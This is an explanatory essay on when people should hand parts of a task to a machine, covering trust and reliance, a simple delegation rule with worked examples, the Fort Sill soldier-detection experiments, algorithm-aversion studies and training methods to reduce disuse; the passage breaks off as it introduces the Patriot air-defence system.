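# Training people to delegate part of a task to a machine without overthinking it

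## What it means to delegate part of a task to a machine

People can choose to hand part of a task to a machine, or the machine can do its part automatically. For example, someone checking a sentence for grammatical errors might see a prompt offering a choice between answering alone and letting an AI system's answer count. By contrast, if a wheel starts to spin as a driver pulls away on an icy road, the car's traction control brakes that wheel or cuts engine power until the tyre grips. The driver sees no prompt and may not notice that anything happened.

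Both cases are delegation, which means letting a machine do all or part of a task so that its output stands as the result. The prompt about the sentence is an explicit choice, in which a person must decide between their own judgement and the machine's. Traction control is built-in assistance, which acts as part of the equipment without asking the user each time. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) draws much the same distinction between autopilots or cruise control, which an operator switches on and off, and a car's automatic transmission. An operator needs a strategy for when to use an autopilot but doesn't need one for an automatic transmission.

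When a person asks a machine for ideas, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call it consultation rather than delegation, because the person keeps the final decision. Their paper, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, reports the experiment that included the grammar task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation more narrowly, as involving a transfer of authority and responsibility, normally for tasks more complex than a routine subroutine. Traction control would not meet that definition, although it takes over part of the driver's job without the driver having to decide first.

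### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will do a task well, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Lee and See argued for separating the two in *Trust in automation* (2004), because earlier writers had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions alike. They borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. So an operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, but run out of time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). High trust scores on a questionnaire are therefore poor evidence that people use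 a machine well.

The decision to delegate also depends on how much people trust themselves. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, proposed that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. On this account, making an aid more reliable doesn't affect whether people use it until they believe it is more reliable than they are. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues, with 240 participants, suggests that people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy affect delegation more than their confidence in themselves does.

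People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The usual terms for these errors come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance on automation misuse and its neglect or underuse disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance. Dzindolet and colleagues defined the first two more sharply, based on what a rational decision maker would do. Misuse is relying on a machine when one's own judgement would give better results, and disuse is not relying on it when the machine would give better results. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators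 rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

Either failure can come from an appraisal error, in which a person misjudges whether they or the machine is better at the task, or from an intent error, in which they know which is better but choose the other. More information might correct appraisal errors, but its effect on intent errors is less clear.

In these definitions, "better results" has to mean better odds at the moment of choosing, but many experiments score reliance by how the choice turned out. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took what they call the traditional view, which counts accepting a wrong answer as over-reliance and rejecting a right one as under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this scoring leads to contradictions. When people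 with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet the outcome-based score often attributes most of the loss to their accepting wrong advice, as if they relied on it too much. The objection seems right, because someone who would be right 55% of the time alone and follows a machine that is right 85% of the time will accept some wrong answers without misusing the machine.

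Calibrated reliance means relying on the machine when it is better than the person and not otherwise. It is the behavioural counterpart of Lee and See's calibrated trust, in which a person's trust matches what the automation can do. In their scheme, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. They add that, besides being at the correct level overall, trust should have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole.

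People find it hard to judge an AI separately on each kind of task. Biswas and colleagues had each participant work with one simulated AI on three kinds of task, and fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, though rational users would have started afresh each time. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they moved their estimates in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, requires. They learned this slowly even though they saw the correct answer after every trial, which users of real systems often do not.

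### The delegation rule

A person should hand over an item when the machine's chance of being right, less the cost of using and checking it, exceeds the person's own chance. In symbols, delegate when

*m* − *c* > *h*

where *m* is the machine's chance of being right on that item, *h* is the person's, and *c* is the cost.

The extra effort of using the machine has to be put in the same units as the chances of a right answer, and *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a model for doing this. A worker gains an amount *b* from a right answer and loses an amount *ℓ* from a wrong one, so the difference between the two outcomes is *b* + *ℓ*. Dividing the extra effort by *b* + *ℓ* gives *c*. A value of 0.05 means that the person would give up five percentage points of accuracy to avoid the effort. Two minutes of extra effort therefore gives a large *c* for a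 trivial item and a very small one for a medical diagnosis. If the machine saves effort overall, *c* is negative, and delegating can be worthwhile even when the machine is slightly less accurate than the person.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Half of the items in a task are easy, and the person gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and the person gets 55% of them right. The machine gets 85% of each kind right. For now, the example leaves out the time, effort and money needed to use the machine.

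| Who answers | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answers everything | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Machine answers everything | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Person delegates a random half | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Person keeps the easy items, delegates the hard ones | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Person keeps the hard items, delegates the easy ones | 85% | 55% | 70% |

In the last three rows, the person delegates half of the items, but the results range from 70% to 90%. Willingness to delegate is the same in all three, so the difference comes from which items they delegate. To choose the right ones, the person needs metaknowledge, or knowledge of which questions they can answer correctly.

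Choosing which items to delegate beats the 85% accuracy that the machine reaches alone only if the person recognises items as easy or hard more than 75% of the time. If the person recognises an item correctly with probability *q* and acts on that judgement, overall accuracy is 90% × *q* plus 70% × (1 − *q*). Guessing, with *q* at one half, gives the 80% of random delegation. Someone who sorts two items in three correctly reaches about 83%, which is better than chance but worse than letting the machine answer everything.

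Guo and colleagues measure these two problems separately. Their baseline is the better of person alone and machine alone, here 85%. Their benchmark is what a perfectly rational chooser would score with the information available, here 90%, so combining person and machine can add at most 5 points. They split any shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items. They count only items on which person and machine disagree, since otherwise nobody can tell whose answer the person took. If we apply the measures more loosely to every item in the example, the random delegator has no reliance loss, because half is the right amount to delegate, and the whole 10-point shortfall is discrimination loss. The person who answers everything alone has a 15-point shortfall,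 all of it reliance loss. Urging the random delegator to trust the machine more would address the wrong problem, though it might still raise their score, since delegating everything would bring them up to 85%.

If each use of the machine carries a penalty equivalent to 12 points, delegating everything is worth 73%, slightly less than the 75% the person manages alone. The hard items should still go to the machine, because 73% is well above the 55% the person manages on them. The person should keep those too only if the penalty exceeds 30 points.

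Some tasks are inherently harder or riskier to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check the result) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo it). A computer can check a formal proof, whereas open-ended research takes laborious oversight. Deleting a database may do far more harm than writing a bad draft of an email.

### What overthinking can mean

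Under the rule, overthinking can mean deliberation that leads people to keep work they should hand over. Someone dwells on a hard item, finds reasons for an answer, and becomes more attached to it than a 55% record warrants. Overthinking can also mean deliberation that takes more effort than it is worth, even if it ends in the right decision. In the example, perfect sorting adds 5 points over letting the machine answer everything. If deciding item by item takes more effort than those 5 points are worth, even perfect sorting is a waste.

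Kirlik gives the example of multiplying 28 by 34. A computer multiplies them millions of times faster than a person, but writing a program to do it takes longer than working it out by hand. He also studied a laboratory simulation in which crews flew a scout helicopter while typing commands to four other craft. The experimenters expected people working alone to switch on the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards, but none of the five did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one hardly ever used it, and two switched between modes regardless of whether they were typing. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. The autopilot also flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed. Kirlik's modelling suggested that many of the participants may have been acting sensibly. People who seem to a designer to be underusing automation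 can be judging *c* correctly, though a simulation with five people can't show how often this happens.

Deliberation has another side, because a person who thinks about the machine's answer may catch its errors. Huang and colleagues put this into their model. If a check catches a share *k* of the machine's errors, and the person then redoes those items, the chance of a right answer rises from *m* to

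*m* + (1 − *m*) × *k* × *h*

On the hard items in the example, a check that catches 40% of errors raises accuracy from 85% to 88.3%. A check that caught every error would raise it to about 93%, which is better than the person or the machine manages alone. But extra checking has diminishing returns. In one of the formulas Huang and colleagues use, with a middling value for the worker's skill at checking, half of the maximum effort catches 63% of errors and the other half catches only 23% more. They also assume that each further bit of checking is more demanding than the last, as the person moves from spotting obvious slips to redoing the calculation or calling an expert. Checking should therefore stop at some point, and a better machine leaves fewer errors to justify continuing.

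That point depends on who bears the effort of checking and who bears the loss from a mistake. Huang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational worker can check less than the employer would want, because the worker does the checking but may bear only part of the loss. The employer may see this as careless, even though the worker sees no reason to go on thinking.

People sometimes reject right answers when they check them, which matters for overthinking, but the model assumes they never do. If the check that catches 40% of the machine's errors on hard items also rejects 10% of its correct answers, and the person redoes every rejected item with their usual 55% accuracy, accuracy comes to about 84.5%, slightly worse than accepting everything unread. With these numbers, a check improves accuracy only if it rejects wrong answers at more than 4.6 times the rate at which it rejects right ones,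 even without counting the effort of checking.

So arithmetic can't determine whether people should think more or less about a machine's answers. That depends on how well they tell its errors from its successes, which only experiments can show, and the results so far are mixed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, interventions were reported to improve appropriate reliance in seven studies, to have a negative influence in five and to have no clear effect in six. Methods that made people think more were mostly among those that helped, which is evidence against general advice to think less. But 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and nearly half set them tasks unrelated to any expertise they had.

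## Experiments that asked people to choose between their own answers and a machine's

Around 2000, the psychologists Mary Dzindolet, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and their colleagues ran experiments in which students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with help from a machine. The students relied on the machine too much in one version of the task and too little in another. The researchers attributed the difference to when the machine's answer appeared.

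### Looking for soldiers on slides of Fort Sill

In both versions, students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier, sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well hidden. The machine was a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It showed a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent".

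In Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues' *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), students saw a detector's answer before giving their own. The experiment used 226 slides and 91 students, some of whom worked without the detector. The rest had one that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and they knew its accuracy. Students could take as long as they liked to answer. Those with the detector had an error rate of .27 when it was wrong and .13 when it was right, and this gap appeared at all three accuracy levels. The researchers counted errors after wrong advice as misuse and errors after right advice as disuse, so they concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

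In the other version, described in Dzindolet and colleagues' report on automation use, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer, so it couldn't influence theirs. After 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. All of them then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, 67% did so after learning that the machine had made half as many errors as they had.

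| | Machine's answer first | Student's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| What the student decides | Whether a soldier is present, slide by slide | Whose answers will earn the reward, once |
| What the student knows about accuracy | The detector's accuracy, from early on | For some students, both error counts, at the end |
| What the researchers measured | Errors after wrong advice and after right advice | Share of students choosing their own answers |
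| Result | .27 after wrong advice, .13 after right advice | 81% in one experiment, 67% in another |
| Researchers' reading | Mostly misuse | Mostly disuse |

The choice about coupons is an unusually clear test of the delegation rule. Neither option took more effort, so the cost *c* was zero, and students who had learned that the detector made fewer errors than they did knew that *m* was larger than *h*. Those who still chose their own answers made an intent error, unless they doubted the error counts.

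Choosing their own answers cost students little, though. Suppose a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the detector made 20. On ten trials, the student's answers would earn $4.00 on average and the detector's $4.50. Someone might reasonably give up 50 cents' worth of cafeteria food to be paid for their own work.

### The reasons students gave

The experimenters asked students to justify their choice in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted themselves more than the detector. Others wrote about fairness. One student wanted the coupons to depend on their own performance because "it seems more 'fair' to me", and another thought people should earn rewards according to how well they had done.

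Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted the remarks about fairness as a sense of moral obligation to rely on oneself. Nine of the students who had worked with the detector (17%) gave reasons of this kind, compared with 24 of those whose helper was another person (44%). The difference seems to reflect a reluctance to take credit for someone else's work, which people feel more strongly when the helper is human. A dislike of machines would not easily explain it.

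Among students who had learned that the detector made about as many errors as they did, 71% justified relying on themselves by saying that they wouldn't earn more by switching. They were right, so this wasn't disuse. But they wouldn't have earned less either, and the researchers suspect that keeping their own answers gave them an illusion of control. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law journal article, also lists agency and control among the mechanisms that put people off algorithms.

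The distrust some students reported is puzzling, because students had expected the detector to be very accurate. Before one experiment, the researchers told half the students that they would see a detector's answers and the other half that they would see a previous participant's. They warned both groups that the helper wasn't perfect. On average, students expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides (93% correct) and the person to make about 46 (77% correct).

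In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found the same mismatch across three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University. Students spoke more favourably of automated aids than of human ones, but they were more likely to underuse the automated aids. The researchers attribute this to a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that machines hardly ever go wrong. Someone who holds it may see a machine's mistake as a sign that the machine is faulty, but a person's mistake as normal. A detector that made 30 errors would outperform a student who made 60, but it would still make twice as many errors as students expected. The researchers inferred the schema from the mismatch and didn't test it separately in these experiments.

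Overconfidence may also have contributed. Dzindolet and colleagues think people tend to overestimate their own ability, and they report that feedback showing the detector performed better reduced disuse. In the experiments with the 81% and 67% results, most students still chose their own answers after getting feedback.

### Automation bias and the framework of automation use

The researchers attributed the results of the students who saw the detector's answer first to automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term for using a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which Skitka and her colleagues found two forms of it. People made errors of commission when they obeyed a wrong computer prompt that foolproof instruments contradicted. They made errors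 of omission when they failed to respond to a problem that the gauges displayed but the aid did not flag. People with the aid were less vigilant during these omission events than people who faced the same events without it.

Pilots behaved similarly in an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy that Dzindolet and colleagues cite. Many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. Dzindolet and colleagues also open their report with the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that was descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon and, out of habit, picked the first entry the flight computer listed, which was a beacon at Bogotá. The aircraft began turning towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain.

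Automation bias can explain why people follow a machine too readily, but not why they ignore one. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore built a framework of automation use with three kinds of process, including cognitive and social ones. Automation bias is the cognitive process. The social processes include comparing trust in the machine with trust in oneself, as well as the wish for control and the sense of obligation that appeared in the students' written reasons.

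The motivational processes concern effort. People try harder when they think their effort will make a difference and the result is worth it. Someone who believes the machine is better than they are may feel dispensable and stop trying, much as members of a group sometimes leave the work to the others. Tiredness, boredom and other tasks make it harder to put in effort. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants relied too much on an automated monitor only when they also had two other tasks to do by hand. They relied on it too much when its accuracy stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25%, but appropriately when its accuracy switched between those levels every ten minutes.

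When the stakes are higher, people should care more about the result and put in more effort, which in the framework means using the machine less. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore suggest that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat, and they mention soldiers in the Gulf War who said they had turned their automated systems off. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse among their students. These predictions seem to conflict, and the experiments couldn't show which was right because the rewards never varied.

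### Does being asked cause disuse?

Dzindolet and colleagues call their evidence for automation bias "indirect" because it comes from comparing separate experiments. Those experiments differed in more than the timing of the advice. One measured how advice affected each answer, while the other measured a single decision about payment. The same student could easily be swayed by the detector on doubtful slides and still want to be paid for their own answers. The soldier experiments therefore don't establish that people accept a machine's help when it simply appears and refuse it when asked to choose.

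Calling the .27 and .13 result misuse is also a problem because it scores reliance by how each answer turned out, the method that Guo and colleagues criticise. In the earlier invented example, the best strategy was to keep the easy items and delegate the hard ones. If a person's errors on easy items are unrelated to the machine's, following this strategy means getting 52.5% of items wrong when the machine is wrong and 2.5% when it is right, which is severe misuse by the soldier experiment's definitions.

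Students with the best detector may even have used it too little. If the .27 and .13 rates applied to the group whose detector was 90% accurate, those students would have been wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 10% if they had accepted every answer from the detector. At the same rates, students with the 60% detector would have been wrong about 19% of the time, well below the detector's own error rate of 40%. These estimates are rough because the researchers calculated their error rates from a signal-detection measure rather than by counting mistakes, and the published rates pool all three groups. Still, the estimates cast doubt on the idea that misuse was the main problem for everyone.

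A proper test would give everyone the same task and the same machine, and randomly vary when its advice appears and what people have to decide. The soldier experiments didn't do this, but research on forecasting has come closer.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, also made people choose once between themselves and a machine, but varied what people had seen of each beforehand. In their first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had performed relative to their classmates, using information such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made predictions.

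Before choosing, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten further students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Nobody could use their own forecasts for some students and the model's for the rest.

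In every group, human forecasts had more error than the model's, by 15–29% in the business-school task and by 90–97% in a task that involved ranking US states by airline passengers. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, the model did better than the human for 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, yet they were still among the people least likely to bet on it.

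People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes had no significant effect on their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for human forecasts over better algorithmic ones, and argued that seeing an algorithm err is one of its causes.

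Their results offer some support for the idea that people expect perfection from machines. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to give exactly the right rank for about 30 of the 50 states. It got 6 right. But those participants also expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people managed only 2. Both expectations were far too high, but only confidence in the model consistently fell after people saw it at work.

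The effect isn't always large. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. In the smaller airline study that this one repeated, the drop among people who had seen the model do better wasn't statistically significant.

People's confidence in themselves also mattered. Most people who were equally confident in the human and the model chose the human, much as the Cameron students kept their own answers when the detector was no better. In another study, some participants earned a bonus whenever a forecast came within 20 percentiles, an easy target, and others were paid according to their average error. Those with the easy target chose the model less often. They were more confident in their own forecasts than the other group was, but about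 equally confident in the model's.

Seeing a machine fail doesn't always make people take over. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could control its three subsystems by hand or leave them to automation. One subsystem failed occasionally, but participants seldom changed how they ran a subsystem during a session, even after a failure. However, the fault occurred under both manual and automatic control, so they had little reason to switch. When a forecasting model makes an error, people can imagine that they would have got that case right.

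### Preferring a machine to other people

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) contrasts the research on algorithm aversion with a well-known 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation", in which Logg and colleagues found that people preferred advice from AI to advice from humans. The two findings are compatible, because people can prefer a machine's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to the machine's.

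*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports an experiment with 2,014 participants. Some were offered a model's forecasts and others were offered another person's, and all were told that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants couldn't alter the forecasts, 46% chose the model over their own judgement, but only 21% chose the other person. People were more willing to rely on the model than on an equally accurate stranger, but more than half of each group preferred their own judgement.

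In one of the 2015 studies, participants chose between the model and another participant, so their own answers weren't an option. Seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it, so a preference for their own answers can't be the whole explanation. People also seem to have a low tolerance for mistakes by machines.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People tended to prefer AI, by a modest 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and didn't think the task called for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. For example, according to MIT, people favour AI for detecting fraud but resist it in therapy and job interviews.

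On this account, the Fort Sill students should have favoured the detector, because spotting a soldier in a photograph needs no personal treatment and they expected the detector to do far better than a person. But their choices about payment didn't favour it. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so surveys may overstate how readily people will delegate.

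*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. The researchers measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same task, in which participants received advice from a decision support system. In the harder rounds, they hid part of the evidence so that participants couldn't check the advice by eye. Members of the public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time, and cadets 44.4%. The researchers counted every such rejection as algorithm aversion, whatever the reason, so the figures don't show that people rejected the advice because it came from a machine.

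### Letting people adjust the machine's answer

The 2016 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues also comes closest to providing the test that the soldier experiments lacked. In its first study, 288 participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. The researchers told all participants that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then randomly assigned them to different ways of using the model.

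One group had to use the model for all 20 forecasts, without changes, or not at all, and only 32% chose it. In another group, people who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, people who chose the model could overrule it on 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it.

A fourth group made no choice in advance. They saw the model's forecast for each student before giving their own, as the Fort Sill students had seen the detector's answer, and could use it however they liked. Their forecasts ended up 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average. The all-or-nothing group also wrote down forecasts, without seeing the model's, and these were 18.7 percentiles away. But some of that group had chosen to have the model's forecasts count instead of their own. The forecasts that counted were therefore about 12.7 percentiles away on average, if the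 people who chose the model were otherwise like the rest. The group that saw the model's forecasts first still stayed significantly closer to them.

With the same task, model and pay, people relied more on a machine when they saw its answer first than when they had to accept or refuse it outright, which supports what Dzindolet and colleagues inferred. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the answer early from the effect of being free to use part of it.

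The experiment does cast doubt on the idea that being asked to choose puts people off using the model. The groups who could adjust or overrule the model also faced an explicit choice, and about three quarters of them accepted the model. People seem to have been put off instead by giving up all control over the result.

People didn't need much control over the model to be more willing to choose it. In a second study, with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. People adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved them by 1.3 on average, which could hardly have made much difference to a model with an average error of 17.5.

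People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. Their adjustments often made its forecasts worse, but an employer might accept slightly worse forecasts if people would otherwise refuse to use the model.

Dietvorst and colleagues then tested whether people remain this willing after seeing the model make mistakes. In a third study, 818 participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how large their errors had been, and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had had to use its forecasts as given. That gap may be partly an artefact, because people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own and so hadn't seen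 how badly they would have done.

People were more accurate when they could adjust the model's answers only within a limit. In the second round, average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who could adjust the model's answers by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. The model alone had an error of 18.2. People had picked their own methods, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But people who were randomly offered limited adjustments also did better overall than those offered unlimited adjustments.

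The Fort Sill students could not have adjusted the detector's answers by two percentiles, because each answer was a yes or no about a soldier. The closest equivalent would have been to count the detector's answers but let the students overrule a few. The forecasting results suggest that many more students would have accepted the detector on those terms, though they would then have needed to pick the right slides to overrule.

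Other work also suggests that the way people interact with an algorithm matters. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The remedies had a small effect overall, 0.23 standard deviations, but changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had an effect of 0.55. They also consider some approaches promising that don't rely on giving people control, such as telling them how many others found the algorithm useful.

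Nearly all of these results come from students or people recruited online, who had no relevant information that the machine lacked. Professionals sometimes have such information. For example, a sales forecaster may know about a promotion missing from the model's data, and a tight limit on adjustments would then throw away useful information. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this and say research with professional forecasters would be especially useful.

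Professionals may also be harder to persuade. In a 2009 survey by Vrieze and Grove, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites two papers for the claim that experts in a subject are often more averse to algorithms. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse as a result.

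## Training operators to rely on a machine that outperforms them

An operator who turns down a better machine may be making an appraisal error, which is misjudging whether the machine is better, or an intent error, which is knowing the machine is better and refusing it anyway. Better information can correct an appraisal error, but an operator making an intent error already knows the machine is better. So Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce, who had worked on the Fort Sill experiments, looked for a remedy for each error.

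When the machine really is better, there are four possibilities:

| Operator believes | Operator uses | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is better | The machine | None | Good choice |
| The machine is better | Own judgement | Intent | Disuse |
| Own judgement is better | Own judgement | Appraisal | Disuse |
| Own judgement is better | The machine | Both, cancelling out | Good choice by luck |

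Researchers can't tell from operators' behavior alone which error causes their disuse. They have to ask operators which option they think is better, or tell them which is better and see whether they still refuse the machine. The same is true of misuse, since an operator may follow a poor machine because they overrate it or because nobody will blame them for following it.

### Feedback and scenario training

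In *Automation Usage Decisions*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) tried two kinds of training with the soldier-detection task. With performance feedback, operators learned how many errors they and the machine had made. Scenario training, which targeted intent errors, walked them through decisions about whether to use a machine. Of the operators who received neither, 84% relied on themselves even though the machine was better. The figure was 55% with feedback alone and 29% with both.

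Suppose each person in a group gets 80% of answers right and the machine gets 90%. If 84% of the group refuse the machine, the group's final answers are 81.6% correct on average. With 55% refusing, accuracy is 84.5%, and with 29% refusing, it is 87.1%. Both kinds of training together would therefore achieve more than half of the remaining possible gain, provided the people who refuse are no better at the task than the rest.

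Feedback removed 29 of the original 84 percentage points of error, but some of the remaining 55 may have started as appraisal errors. Some operators may have both misjudged the machine and wanted their own work to count. Feedback would correct their belief without changing their choice, turning an appraisal error into an intent error. Showing operators only the error counts might then seem useless to an employer, even though it had removed one of two obstacles.

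As in the earlier experiments, many people still refused to rely on the machine after receiving accurate information. Scenario training seems to have eliminated nearly half of the refusals that remained after feedback (26 points out of 55).

Disuse rates can't show whether scenario training taught people to use the machine only when it outperforms them or just to favour it. Either lesson would produce the same improvement when the machine is better, but a general preference for machines would do harm when the machine is worse. Anyone adopting this training should therefore also test it with a machine that performs worse than the trainees.

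### Competing with the machine

People may make intent errors partly because they see the machine as a rival. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Effects of Human-Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*. They called it the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, beat it and died from the effort.

The researchers varied how much operators had personally invested in unaided performance. Some chose between the machine and themselves, while others chose between the machine and another person, so that their own performance wasn't at stake. The operators had error counts, which should have prevented most mistakes about which performed better.

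Operators choosing between a machine and their own work refused a better machine more often than those choosing between a machine and another person. They were also less likely to use a worse machine. Poor arithmetic can't explain this pattern, because it would not consistently lead people to reject the machine. Personal investment seems to make people favour their own work regardless of which performs better, which reduces their accuracy when the machine is better but helps them avoid its errors when it is worse.

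The result fits the written reasons of the Fort Sill students, many of whom wanted to earn coupons by their own efforts. It also suggests a drawback to performance feedback. Error counts correct a mistaken belief about who is better, but they also put the operator's score next to the machine's, which could encourage the operator to compete. Scenario training might help partly by making the decision feel less like a contest, although the disuse rates don't show how it worked.

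An employer could avoid some of the operator's rivalry with the machine by having a supervisor decide when to use the machine's answers, since a supervisor has less personal investment in how well the operator performs unaided. But the supervisor may also know less about the particular item. If the operator can recognise the cases that the machine gets wrong, taking the decision away would waste that knowledge.

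### Seeing mistakes and explaining them

Feedback can also lose its effect when people see the machine make mistakes. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which Cameron University students searched the slides with an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, and seeing obvious mistakes undid the benefit of learning that the aid performed better than they did.

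An aid's obvious mistakes can lead people to think they outperform it, because their own mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the aid makes 20 errors on 200 slides, ten of them on slides where the soldier is in plain view. A student makes 40 errors, all on slides where the soldier is so well hidden that the student never notices anything wrong. From what the student can see, the aid has made ten mistakes and the student none. Even after learning the totals, the student may still think the aid is worse because they remember it missing soldiers who were easy to spot.

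Students who were told why the aid might err didn't lose trust in this way. The explanation raised both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it. It may have made mistakes seem normal to students who had expected the aid to be almost perfect.

However, the explanation raised reliance on good and bad aids equally. If people are right 75% of the time and the explanation persuades a further 20% of them to hand over the task, the group's accuracy rises by 3 percentage points with an aid that is 90% accurate and falls by 3 with one that is 60% accurate. The explanation helps only if someone has already checked that the aid is more accurate than the people using it.

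To rely on a machine selectively, people need to recognise the circumstances in which it fails. Lessons built from its error patterns are meant to teach them this. People can understand why a machine errs without knowing how often it errs or whether it is likely to be wrong now. An explanation that only makes errors seem understandable may remove a useful reason for caution.

### What Patriot crews learned before the Iraq war

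The students at Cameron mostly needed persuading to use a better machine, but the crews of the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, had learned to trust theirs too much. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

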